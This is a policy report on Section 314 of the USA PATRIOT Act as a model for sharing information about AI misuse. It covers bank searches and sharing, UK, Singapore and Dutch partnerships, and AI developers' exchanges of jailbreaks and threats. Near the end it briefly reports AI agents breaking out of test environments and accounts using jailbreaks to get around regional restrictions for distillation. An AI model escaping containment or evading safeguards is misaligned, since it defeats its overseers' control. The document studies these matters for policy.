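# Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act as a model for sharing information about AI misuse

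## How do Sections 314(a) and 314(b) work?

Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, lets US investigators and financial institutions exchange information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. Under Section 314(a), investigators can have thousands of banks and other institutions search their records for a named suspect. Section 314(b) lets institutions warn each other about suspicious customers and shields them from lawsuits over the warnings.

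Congress was trying to address the problem that evidence of financial crime can be scattered across banks. A person who moves stolen money can pass it through accounts at several banks, so that each bank sees only some of the transfers. Sidley's *Beyond AML*, a law firm's commentary on the program, gives the example of a single transfer, login or withdrawal that looks ordinary until someone compares it with another bank's records. Sharing those records directly is legally risky because banks owe their customers confidentiality under contracts, state law and federal statutes such as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle customers' personal information. A bank that tells a competitor that an innocent customer is a likely fraudster may be sued. AI developers face a similar problem, since a person whom one developer bans for misuse can open an account with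 another.

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires financial institutions to keep records and report to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the Act and runs both Section 314 programs. When a bank suspects certain crimes, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, and it may not reveal to the customer or to another bank that the report exists. Other banks therefore learn nothing from the report, and an investigator who reads it still does not know where else the suspect keeps money.

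### Section 314(a): the search for a named suspect

Congress left most of the design of this channel to the Treasury. The statute, published on govinfo, told the Treasury to write rules within 120 days encouraging law enforcement to share information with financial institutions about people "reasonably suspected based on credible evidence" of terrorist acts or money laundering. The duty to search records comes from the rule FinCEN then wrote, published on eCFR as *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*.

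To start a search, a law enforcement agency sends FinCEN a written certification. The agency must state that each person or organization it names is engaged in terrorist activity or money laundering, or is reasonably suspected of it based on credible evidence. It must also name a contact person and supply enough identifiers, such as a date of birth, an address or a Social Security number, for a bank to tell the suspect from someone with a similar name. Only federal agencies could make requests at first, but a 2010 change opened the channel to state, local and certain foreign agencies, and to FinCEN itself, according to a December 2025 FinCEN filing on OMB.report, a site that collects federal paperwork notices. According to the same filing, FinCEN also requires an agency in a money laundering case to certify that the matter is significant and that traditional methods of investigation have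 failed to find the information. The rule does not require a judge's approval at this stage and relies instead on the agency's certification and FinCEN's review of it.

FinCEN then sends the names out in batches. As FinCEN (2025) describes the procedure in its fact sheet on the program, it notifies a designated contact at each institution every two weeks that new requests are waiting on a secure website. The institution has to look for three things:

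- any account that the suspect holds now;
- any account that the suspect held during the past 12 months;
- any other transaction by or for the suspect during the past six months, if the law requires a record of it or the institution keeps one electronically.

An institution that finds a match has two weeks to report it. If it finds none, FinCEN instructs it not to reply, which spares thousands of institutions from filing empty reports. A match report gives the suspect's name, the account number or the date and type of the transaction, and the identifying details that the suspect provided at the time. It does not include account statements or account history. FinCEN calls the result "lead information only", and an investigator who wants documents must still use a subpoena or other legal process and meet the standard it requires. FinCEN had handled 9,091 requests in this way by June 2026, according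 to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

The rule classifies the match report as information that federal law requires the institution to report. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which restricts the government's access to bank records, both exempt such information, so neither privacy law prevents the institution from reporting a match.

A bank may not disclose to outsiders that FinCEN has asked about anyone. It may use the request to decide whether to open or keep an account, but Section 314(a) does not require it to turn away or stop serving a named suspect. This makes sense for investigators, who often want an account to stay open so that they can trace the money. The bank also does not have to watch for accounts that the suspect opens later, unless the request tells it to. The rule gives the person named no way to learn of the search or correct a mistaken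 match, even though a bank may close the account because of one.

### Section 314(b): banks comparing notes

The second channel runs between institutions and is voluntary. The conditions stand in a companion rule, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*.

Only financial institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering program may take part in 314(b) sharing. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) listed them: banks, casinos, money transmitters and similar businesses, securities brokers, mutual funds, insurers, futures brokers, dealers in precious metals and jewels, credit card system operators, loan companies and the government-sponsored housing lenders. An online marketplace or a telephone company that notices the same scam may not take part unless it also runs one of these businesses. Associations made up entirely of eligible institutions may also take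 part. FinCEN accepted in 2020 that an outside firm, such as a provider of compliance services, could set up and operate such an association, so a technology company could run one even if it is not eligible to join.

An institution that wants to share information must first file a notice with FinCEN, and must file again every year. Before each exchange, it must take reasonable steps to verify that the other party has also filed, usually by checking a list that FinCEN keeps for participants. The two can then discuss "individuals, entities, organizations, and countries" that they suspect of possible terrorist activity or money laundering. FinCEN explained in 2020 that an institution needs a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to activity that may involve one of these crimes, but need not have concluded that the activity is suspicious. An institution that receives a request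 can decline to respond.

The rule lets a bank use what it learns to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or maintain an account or carry out a transaction, and to meet its other duties under the Bank Secrecy Act rules. The bank may not use the information for marketing or to poach a rival's good customers. Allowing its use in account and transaction decisions goes further than the statute, which limits information received under Section 314 to identifying and reporting terrorist acts and money laundering. This matters a great deal in practice, because a warning from one bank can lead another to refuse or close a person's account. Each institution must also keep procedures to protect the information, but it can use those it already has for customer data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

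A bank may not show another bank a SAR, or disclose anything that would reveal whether one exists. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) cites 2025 FinCEN guidance that the Bank Secrecy Act does not forbid sharing the transactions and documents behind a SAR. The one exception to this secrecy is that institutions filing or considering a joint SAR may discuss it freely among themselves. Filing a SAR has its own protection from liability, separate from Section 314(b), and the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, confirms that this protection extends to joint reports.

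Under the rule, a financial institution that is subject to SAR requirements must file a SAR if information shared by another institution leads it to suspect money laundering or terrorist activity. If the crime is ongoing, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

### The safe harbor and its edges

An institution that follows these steps gets a safe harbor, which is legal protection from liability. Under the statute, an institution that transmits, receives or shares information for the purposes of identifying and reporting such activities "shall not be liable to any person". The protection applies to claims under federal, state and local laws and regulations, state constitutions, and contracts, including arbitration agreements. It covers both the disclosure and "any failure to provide notice of such disclosure" to the person concerned. A customer therefore cannot sue the bank for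 breaking a promise of confidentiality or for not telling them about the disclosure.

An institution loses the safe harbor's protection if it fails to notify FinCEN, does not check the other party's registration, or breaks the rules on use and security. Neither the statute nor the rule makes accuracy a condition of protection, so a bank that follows the procedure is still protected when it shares a mistaken suspicion, and the customer whom a second bank then turns away may never find out why. The text of the safe harbor covers disclosure and does not mention account closures or foreign law. A bank that closes an account needs another legal basis, usually its contract with the customer. Clyde & Co note that an American bank may share what it has learned with a foreign affiliate for the permitted purposes, but that the safe harbor applies only if the affiliate itself counts as a financial institution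 under the rule.

The main dispute is how far the protection from liability extends to fraud. The statute names terrorism and money laundering but not fraud. FinCEN connects fraud to the statute through the federal criminal definition of money laundering, which covers the proceeds of "specified unlawful activities", including mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. Someone who handles the proceeds of a scam is therefore often laundering money, so a bank that suspects the scam has grounds to suspect money laundering.

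FinCEN had already told banks in its *Guidance on the Scope of Permissible Information Sharing* (2009) that they could share information about transactions they suspected of involving the proceeds of such crimes. In the 2020 fact sheet, it said that banks no longer had to identify specific proceeds, and that they could share information about attempted transactions or attempts to recruit "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. FinCEN also said banks could share video footage and IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's internet connection.

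Many banks still hesitated. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) puts this down to doubts about the scope of the program and about confidentiality. On June 12, 2026 FinCEN replaced the 2020 fact sheet with one that addresses those doubts directly:

| Question | December 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does suspected fraud qualify? | By implication: fraud appears among the crimes that underlie laundering | Yes, in express terms |
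| What data may banks share? | No limit on type; examples are video footage and IP addresses | No limit on type apart from SARs; the examples now include device identifiers, locations, monitoring alerts and decisions to open or close accounts |
| How may they share it? | In speech or in writing | Also through electronic platforms, in real time as the activity occurs |
| Must it concern the recipient's customers? | Not addressed | No |

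The changes in the lower half of the table may matter more than the headline change on fraud. Stolen money can pass through several accounts in a day, so a warning that arrives after a week of internal review is of little use to the next bank. Banks may also share information without knowing of any link to the recipient's customers. Under the older pattern, one bank asked another about a particular transfer. Now a bank can send a device identifier to a whole group of participants, and each can use its own monitoring system to watch for it. This makes the exchange more like a shared watch list, with similar benefits and dangers.

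Lawyers describe the new fact sheet's threshold slightly differently. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* treats suspicion of fraud alone as enough. Willkie (2026) stays closer to the statute: the bank must suspect possible laundering or terrorist activity, but need not identify the proceeds of a specific fraud. The difference is small when a scam succeeds, since the stolen money has to go somewhere, but it could matter when a scam fails. If a bank blocks a forged payment before any money moves, it has a fraudster to warn others about, but there may be nothing to launder.

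Daniel Stipano, a Davis Polk lawyer who spent over three decades at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, doubts that banks can rely on FinCEN's reading. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, he points out that the statutory safe harbor covers suspected laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud, and that it "has never been tested judicially". A court might disagree with FinCEN. Even if the protection holds, Stipano adds, a customer can still sue and the bank must respond. The newspaper adds that a later administration could rewrite the guidance. FinCEN's record partly supports this. It withdrew its 2009 guidance in 2020 and its 2020 fact sheet in 2026, but both times the replacement was at least as generous.

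Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN now at the advisory firm K2 Integrity, is more favorable. Das concedes that guidance is not binding like a law or regulation, but thinks the new fact sheet gives banks fewer reasons not to take part, because it "unambiguously states that fraud is covered" and explains the legal reasoning. The explicit list of data should also reassure institutions that were nervous about sharing the output of newer technologies.

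Stipano and Das disagree less than they seem to. Stipano is describing what a judge might decide, and Das is describing what a compliance officer will now feel able to do. Das is probably right about compliance officers, especially since the banking regulators have backed FinCEN. On July 9, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) pointed Fed-supervised banks to the fact sheet, and the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent out similar notices the same day. A bank that shares in good faith has little to fear from its examiners, but a private plaintiff could still sue it, since no regulator's letter binds a court. This is why the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance and in the same statement asked Congress for a clear safe harbor.

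### An invented case

Suppose Alder Bank has a customer called Tillman Freight, a trucking company that Ray Tillman runs alone. Over nine days in March, eleven people who have never paid the company before send it a total of $64,000. Each time, Tillman forwards most of the money within hours to Delmar Parts, a company with an account at Birch Bank. A trucking company may well owe money to a parts supplier, so this proves little. Then one of the eleven complains to her bank that she paid a fake invoice, and that bank asks Alder to return her payment.

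Alder's analyst finds Birch on FinCEN's list of participants and calls. She gives the dates and amounts of the transfers, and the IP address and device identifier from Tillman's logins. Birch's analyst finds, and tells her, that the same device opened the Delmar account, that Delmar buys no parts, and that the money is wired abroad the day it arrives.

Each bank now has to decide for itself whether to file a SAR. Both suspect laundering, so both must file. Alder mentions in its report that a Section 314(b) exchange contributed, as FinCEN encourages banks to do. Unless the banks file jointly, however, the two analysts may not tell each other whether they have reported anything, even though they have just reviewed the accounts together. If Birch had instead found ordinary purchases of truck parts, Alder might have decided that no SAR was necessary, an outcome that FinCEN's 2020 fact sheet listed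 among the benefits of sharing.

Alder closes Tillman's account in April. If Tillman sues over the telephone call, Alder has a good defense, because it was registered, it checked that Birch was too, and it suspected that the proceeds of a fraud were being moved. Its defense would be less certain if it had stopped the first payment and then warned Birch about a fraud that had produced no proceeds.

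In September a state detective reads the SARs and wants to know where else Tillman has banked. Ordinary inquiries turn up nothing, so her agency certifies its evidence to FinCEN, which sends out Tillman's name with its next batch. Alder reports a match because it closed his account only five months earlier. Cedar Credit Union, where Tillman closed an account in January, also reports one. A fourth bank, which ended its dealings with him 14 months ago, has no match within the search period and does not reply. The search also misses an account he opened under a stolen identity, because the institutions search for the people named in the request.

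The detective now has Cedar's name and an account number, and obtains a subpoena for the account statements. Cedar may not tell other banks that FinCEN asked about Tillman. If Cedar has registered under Section 314(b), it may still call Alder to exchange information about him, as long as it does not mention FinCEN's request.

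## What have Section 314 and partnerships such as JMLIT achieved?

Investigators get thousands of leads a year from Section 314(a), and banks cite Section 314(b) in tens of thousands of SARs, but FinCEN's figures do not show how much crime either one prevents. Britain and Singapore run smaller partnerships in which banks and officials work more closely together, and they publish figures on arrests, seizures or account closures. Those figures better indicate the effect on crime, but none includes an estimate of what would have happened without the sharing.

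### What FinCEN counts

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 114 law enforcement agencies sent 1,065 requests through Section 314(a), according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. The requests named 6,883 people and organizations and went to 13,887 institutions, which returned 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. The channel is a last resort in money laundering cases, so the searches probably turn up a good deal that investigators did not have.

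A positive response, however, only means that an institution reported a match. The account may be empty or belong to someone else with the same name, and FinCEN does not say how many responses led to a subpoena, a charge or a seizure. Its awards program is the closest it comes to measuring results. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for the fiscal 2025 awards, and 14 of them had used Section 314(a). Agencies choose these cases to show how valuable bank records can be, so the share that used Section 314(a) is probably lower among ordinary cases.

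More than 7,200 institutions had registered under Section 314(b) in the same year, but only about 1,690, or roughly one in four, mentioned it in at least one SAR. About 65,480 SARs mentioned it, or 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed. These figures understate how much banks share, because FinCEN encourages but does not require them to cite the program, and because a call that clears a customer may produce no SAR. They also predate FinCEN's June 2026 fact sheet on fraud, so they cannot show whether the new guidance has made banks less hesitant to share.

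Few Section 314(a) requests concern terrorism. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reports that of the 9,091 requests made between late 2002 and June 23, 2026, 8,151 concerned money laundering and 940 concerned terrorism. The terrorism share has fallen recently, to 58 of 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025 and about 10 of 305 in the second quarter of 2026. This use is lawful, since the statute covered money laundering from the start. But Congress granted the power in response to a rare and extreme threat, and investigators now use it mostly for more common crimes. They are also using it more, with fiscal 2025 alone accounting for more than a tenth of all requests since 2002.

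### The cost, and whether anyone checks the benefit

Banks bear most of the cost of the searches. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, filed in December 2025 to renew the program's paperwork approval, estimates the annual burden on institutions at 555,702 hours and about $67.5 million, compared with $1.1 million in labor for the government.

That estimate looks low. FinCEN assumed 116 requests a year with five subjects each, or 580 subjects, and four minutes of work per subject. It had assumed 32 minutes in 2022, but now thinks most institutions have automated the search. If every institution spent four minutes on each of the 6,883 subjects named in fiscal 2025, the cost would be roughly $700 million. The real figure is unlikely to be that high, since software does not need twelve times as long to check twelve times as many names. FinCEN may also have counted requests differently in the two documents,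 but it does not explain the gap.

Institutions disagree about the burden. One commenter on the renewal called the process manageable for a small community bank, while another said staff at a credit union may need one or two days to review a request. The most common complaint was about false matches. Six organizations asked FinCEN to require more identifying details, because staff have to rule out people who resemble the suspect.

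The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined several times whether bank reporting is worth the effort. *Bank Secrecy Act*, its 2019 audit, found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies tracked measures such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results with banks. Congress then told the Justice Department to supply yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO found in 2022 that none of the agencies the department contacted had provided these statistics, and that agencies largely did not collect such data. These audits concern bank reports in general, but the same lack of data makes it hard to tell whether SARs from Section 314(b) exchanges are more useful than others.

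FinCEN has since published more, including a fiscal 2025 review that counts 5,957 FBI arrests of people connected to bank reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, divided this number by the 28.7 million reports FinCEN received to get a success rate of 0.02%. This comparison is unfair because 21.5 million of those reports are notices of cash transactions, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything, and the FBI is only one of the agencies that use the reports.

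Cato's other, stronger argument is that most reports become useful only after police already suspect someone, when they could get a warrant for the records instead. Figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, support the first half of this: 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025 had a bank report associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The argument is weaker against Section 314(a) than against mass reporting, because a 314(a) request starts with a named suspect and covers only that person. The request still does not require a judge's approval, but a detective could not use a warrant for one bank's records to find out which of 14,000 institutions to try.

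Banks that GAO interviewed for a 2024 report asked FinCEN for more updates on priority threats and more tips on writing useful SARs. FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary program of meetings between officials and financial institutions, provides some of this information. FinCEN says the program's fiscal 2025 meetings covered drug cartels, fentanyl, Iran and fraud, among other subjects, but it does not report any results from them.

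### JMLIT: police and banks on the same case

The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) goes further than FinCEN Exchange because its members work on live investigations. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's fight against serious organized crime, piloted it in 2015 with the Home Office, the City of London Police, the banking trade body UK Finance and a few financial institutions. According to the agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*, JMLIT has grown from 12 partner organizations to more than 200, now including telephone companies, technology firms and cryptocurrency businesses.

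JMLIT shares information under Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which lets a bank give the National Crime Agency information that helps the agency carry out its functions, without breaching a duty of confidence to the customer. The agency can also pass information on. Data protection law still applies. A team at the agency authorizes the case referrals, whereas under Section 314(b) two American banks can contact each other directly.

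The vetted members of JMLIT's operations group handle live cases. Other experts from the public and private sectors study launderers' methods, and the agency issues alerts to warn the wider industry. It issued 13 alerts in the year to March 2026.

Investigators can tell a small vetted group much more than the name and identifiers in a Section 314(a) request. A bank in JMLIT can learn what the police suspect and look for associates and payment patterns that a search for one name would miss. In 2023 JMLIT helped investigate the criminals behind Reveton, an early scheme for renting out ransomware (software that locks a victim's computer until the victim pays). JMLIT found 11 new subjects and a previously unknown bank account. This helped investigators identify several suspects, and Spanish police arrested one of them that year.

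The drawback is that a suspect who banks outside the group may escape notice, whereas FinCEN's broadcast reaches institutions that no detective would have thought to ask. But the broadcast also shows the suspect's name to many more people. FinCEN had 20,095 contacts at these institutions in fiscal 2025, and any of them could tip off the suspect or think worse of an innocent person.

The agency has published results for JMLIT and its related partnerships over their first ten years, and the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* adds the latest year for JMLIT:

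| | 2015 to July 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations supported | Over 1,200 | Not given |
| Accounts linked to crime | Over 10,000 | 1,638 |
| New suspects | Not given | 326 |
| Arrests | Over 419 | 105 |
| Assets | Over £250 million seized or restrained | £47.2 million identified, restrained, seized or filed for civil recovery |

The two columns can't be read as a trend because they count different things. The ten-year total covers arrests that followed directly from the partnerships' intelligence, while the annual one includes outcomes that JMLIT generated "directly or indirectly". The latest asset figure also includes money that investigators have identified but may never recover, and arrests may not lead to convictions. Still, FinCEN does not publish such results for Section 314, and they suggest that the partnership regularly gives detectives something they can use.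 The results are modest compared with the 4.15 million frauds that the official crime survey estimated for England and Wales in the year to September 2025.

The British authorities have since moved toward sharing data in bulk. In July 2024 the agency began a pilot called Data Fusion, in which its officers and staff from several banks analyzed account and transaction data together. The team produced more than 300 pieces of intelligence during the pilot, and the agency made the project permanent in 2025. In one case the team's work led to the arrest of four people on suspicion of laundering cash for a gang from the Western Balkans. By July 2025, police had bailed two of them and released the other two under investigation.

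A further project, the Online Crime Centre, will add telephone and technology companies. One existing scheme shows why this might help. British telephone companies can disconnect SIM cards that fraudsters have used, but the social media and messaging accounts fraudsters opened with those numbers often stay active. The telephone companies now share the blocked numbers through Stop Scams UK, a membership body for telecom, financial and technology companies, so that other members can find and shut down the accounts. The National Crime Agency does not say how many accounts they have found.

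### Singapore and the Netherlands

Singapore has a shared platform, COSMIC, through which banks can warn each other. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. Participation is voluntary and covers three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction (MAS, 2024). A bank may share information about a customer only when the customer shows several warning signs and crosses a set threshold.

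The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) that sharing through COSMIC led to 461 additional suspicious transaction reports in the platform's first year. These reports, Singapore's equivalent of SARs, covered more than S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion). Banks closed 1,152 suspicious accounts. FATF also credited COSMIC directly with the discovery of two suspicious networks, and recommended that Singapore extend it to more institutions and risks.

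Banks in Singapore achieved a larger increase by searching their own data better. In a separate MAS program for major retail banks, data analytics produced 2,694 suspicious transaction reports in the second quarter of 2024 alone, up from 270 in the same quarter of 2022. The programs overlap and cover different risks, so we cannot tell from the numbers which works better. But they suggest that a bank should make full use of its own records before it relies on a competitor's. The two networks are better evidence for sharing than the 461 reports, because one bank would struggle to see a network spread over several banks.

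Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs announced in *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026) that COSMIC will include other major banks and allow information sharing in significant cases. Fintech News Singapore reported in August 2026 that MAS plans to finish the expansion within two years.

Dutch banks tried a more ambitious scheme and had to stop. ING, ABN AMRO, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to look for laundering across their combined transaction data, which meant processing the payments of many customers whom no bank suspected. The Dutch government proposed a law to permit such sharing, but its legal advisers in the Council of State and the national data protection authority both found that the bill lacked adequate safeguards, according to IAPP's *Amendment to Dutch money laundering bill features further restrictions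 on data sharing*. The Rage, a news site that covers financial privacy, reports that a privacy group, the Human Rights in Finance foundation, urged the Dutch central bank to halt the scheme.

In July 2024 the Dutch banks decided to wind down TMNL. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reported that they considered its model incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which takes effect in mid-2027. The regulation still allows some cooperation. The consultancy Projective Group, in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), thinks that it leaves more room for sharing partnerships than current Dutch law does. The problem with TMNL's model was that it pooled everyone's transactions, which neither Section 314(b) nor COSMIC requires.

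### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank that is warned about a customer has a reason to close the account, because keeping a launderer can bring a large fine and losing an ordinary customer costs little. EDRi, the European digital rights network, argues in *Outsourcing crime control* that banks avoid risk by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking, and that the burden often falls on marginalized people who have little means of redress.

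Dutch officials concede part of the problem. Some people feel that banks discriminate against them when they try to open an account or donate to a mosque or church. The Government of the Netherlands' *Combating money laundering and terrorist financing* cites research that attributes this partly to anti-money-laundering measures, and the finance ministry is studying the question again in 2026 and 2027. The finance minister has also acknowledged that the rules had gone too far, according to Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules*.

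This evidence concerns anti-money-laundering controls as a whole, so it does not show how many people lost an account because one bank warned another. But there is good reason to expect sharing to make some mistakes worse. Suppose one bank misreads a customer's payments and warns a second, which closes the account. A third bank then hears that two others had concerns, although only one of them saw anything odd. The customer may not know that the banks talked, and so may be unable to point out the error. Sharing can also clear people when a second bank has records that explain the payments.

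Singapore's main safeguard, apart from the threshold for sharing, is that a bank should not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the platform's watchlist, as The Edge Singapore reported. This is sensible, but it works only if the bank receiving the information makes a real inquiry itself, and a nervous compliance officer can usually find another reason to close an account. MAS recognizes the danger and says it will weigh wider sharing against undue de-risking and customers' confidentiality.

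FATF counted the 1,152 closures as a sign that COSMIC was working. It did not say how many of the affected customers contested the decision, or how many had done nothing wrong. MAS could find out by commissioning an independent review of a sample of the closed accounts before it lets more banks join.

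## What do AI companies and governments already share, and what law protects them?

Large AI developers already warn each other about flaws in their models and about attempts to break into or copy them. The US government is setting up its own channels, mostly for software flaws and AI incidents. Neither arrangement clearly covers a customer who uses an ordinary account to plan harm to someone else, and the law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks probably doesn't either. That law is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

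### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit funded by AI developers, runs the main channel for sharing information between them. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large cloud services, through which many customers use AI models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is not a member.

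The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the three kinds of information that members may share:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would normally refuse, and tampering with the data used to train it.
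- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member may share information about a possible attacker, a method of attack or the technical traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Members may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, which include detecting threats, fixing flaws, testing models and preparing for incidents. So a developer that learns how a rival's model fails may not use that information just to build a better product.

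The FMF's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in fields like biology that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The FMF does not say how many warnings members sent or whether any member closed an account because of one. We can tell that members share useful material, but not how much harm this prevents.

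The FMF plans to try out sharing with other frontier AI companies. The industry has also proposed a new exchange, called SAFE.

### Does the agreement cover a dangerous customer?

Suppose a man opens a paid account in his own name and asks a chatbot to help him plan an attack on a power station. He does not break into anything or use a jailbreak. The developer bans him and wants to warn its rivals.

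His case is hard to fit into the FMF's categories. He had permission to use the model, and it is a stretch to call a plain request "manipulation". Members could have shared a jailbreak as a vulnerability, but he did not need one. The model's ability to help him might be a capability of concern, but that category covers only what the model can do, not who asked it.

There are some legal arguments for sharing his details. Information only has to "relate to" one of the categories, and the examples of threats include "potential threat actors". The permitted uses include profiling such people and improving systems that detect "potential misuse". The FMF had also arranged briefings for members' researchers on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe how people abuse its models.

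These arguments seem weaker to me than the plain wording of the definition, but they are not frivolous.

The limits on use restrict what a member may do with information it has properly received, and do not expand what another member may send. Sharing a briefing on criminals' methods is also very different from sharing a customer's name or payment details. The FMF calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow" and aims it at risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so information about someone planning to sabotage a power station might qualify, but information about a romance scammer would not. The FMF could settle this by adding a sentence to its definition of threats.

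### Distillation: rivals comparing notes

The clearest example of rival AI companies pooling information about hostile users concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers. Companies object to distillation without permission, which lets a competitor imitate a leading model at a fraction of the cost.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts used jailbreaks and got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions through proxy services. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of similar conduct eleven days earlier. The figures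 come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it named.

The average is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares many accounts, and any one developer would find it harder to spot a distiller who spread the work across several developers. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share what they knew through the FMF, so that a company could alert the others when it detected an attack pattern. Later that month, a White House memorandum committed the government to giving US AI companies intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns. The memorandum stated policy and announced no sanctions.

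This shows that fierce competitors can share information about hostile accounts when they want to. But they had unusually good reasons to share in this case, because distillation harms the developers themselves. A scammer mostly harms strangers, so a developer gains little by helping a rival catch one. Fake accounts and jailbreaks also fit the FMF's definition of threats much better than the man with the paid account does.

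The public also has an interest in stopping distillation. Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, told a House subcommittee in June that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026)). But the American companies say the accounts they want to close belong to cheaper competitors, so sharing information about them is more delicate under antitrust law than sharing a warning about a criminal.

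### Channels to and from the government

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center. Other industries already have such centers, where companies and agencies exchange warnings about cyberattacks in near real time. The AI center was still a plan in March 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed it in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act*.

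Meserole would rather the government strengthen its existing channels. Many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's main point of contact with them. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. The FMF runs one of the existing channels, so it has an interest in the government following this advice.

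In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them. The group could help a hospital fix a flaw before criminals exploit it, but identifying those criminals is not part of its stated purpose.

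The federal AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has a wider mandate. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defense official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

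At the task force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The pressure for this came partly from incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, which companies often disclosed only weeks or months later. A reporting system designed for agents that escape from their developers may not collect much about customers who misuse models.

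In early December the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are to hire outside auditors and form safety-monitoring teams by the end of the year, with internal standards and board reviews to follow in January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, none of which concerns sharing information about users.

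The task force also does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that works with infrastructure operators on these threats. Experts said the group could struggle without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

### The 2015 Information Sharing Act

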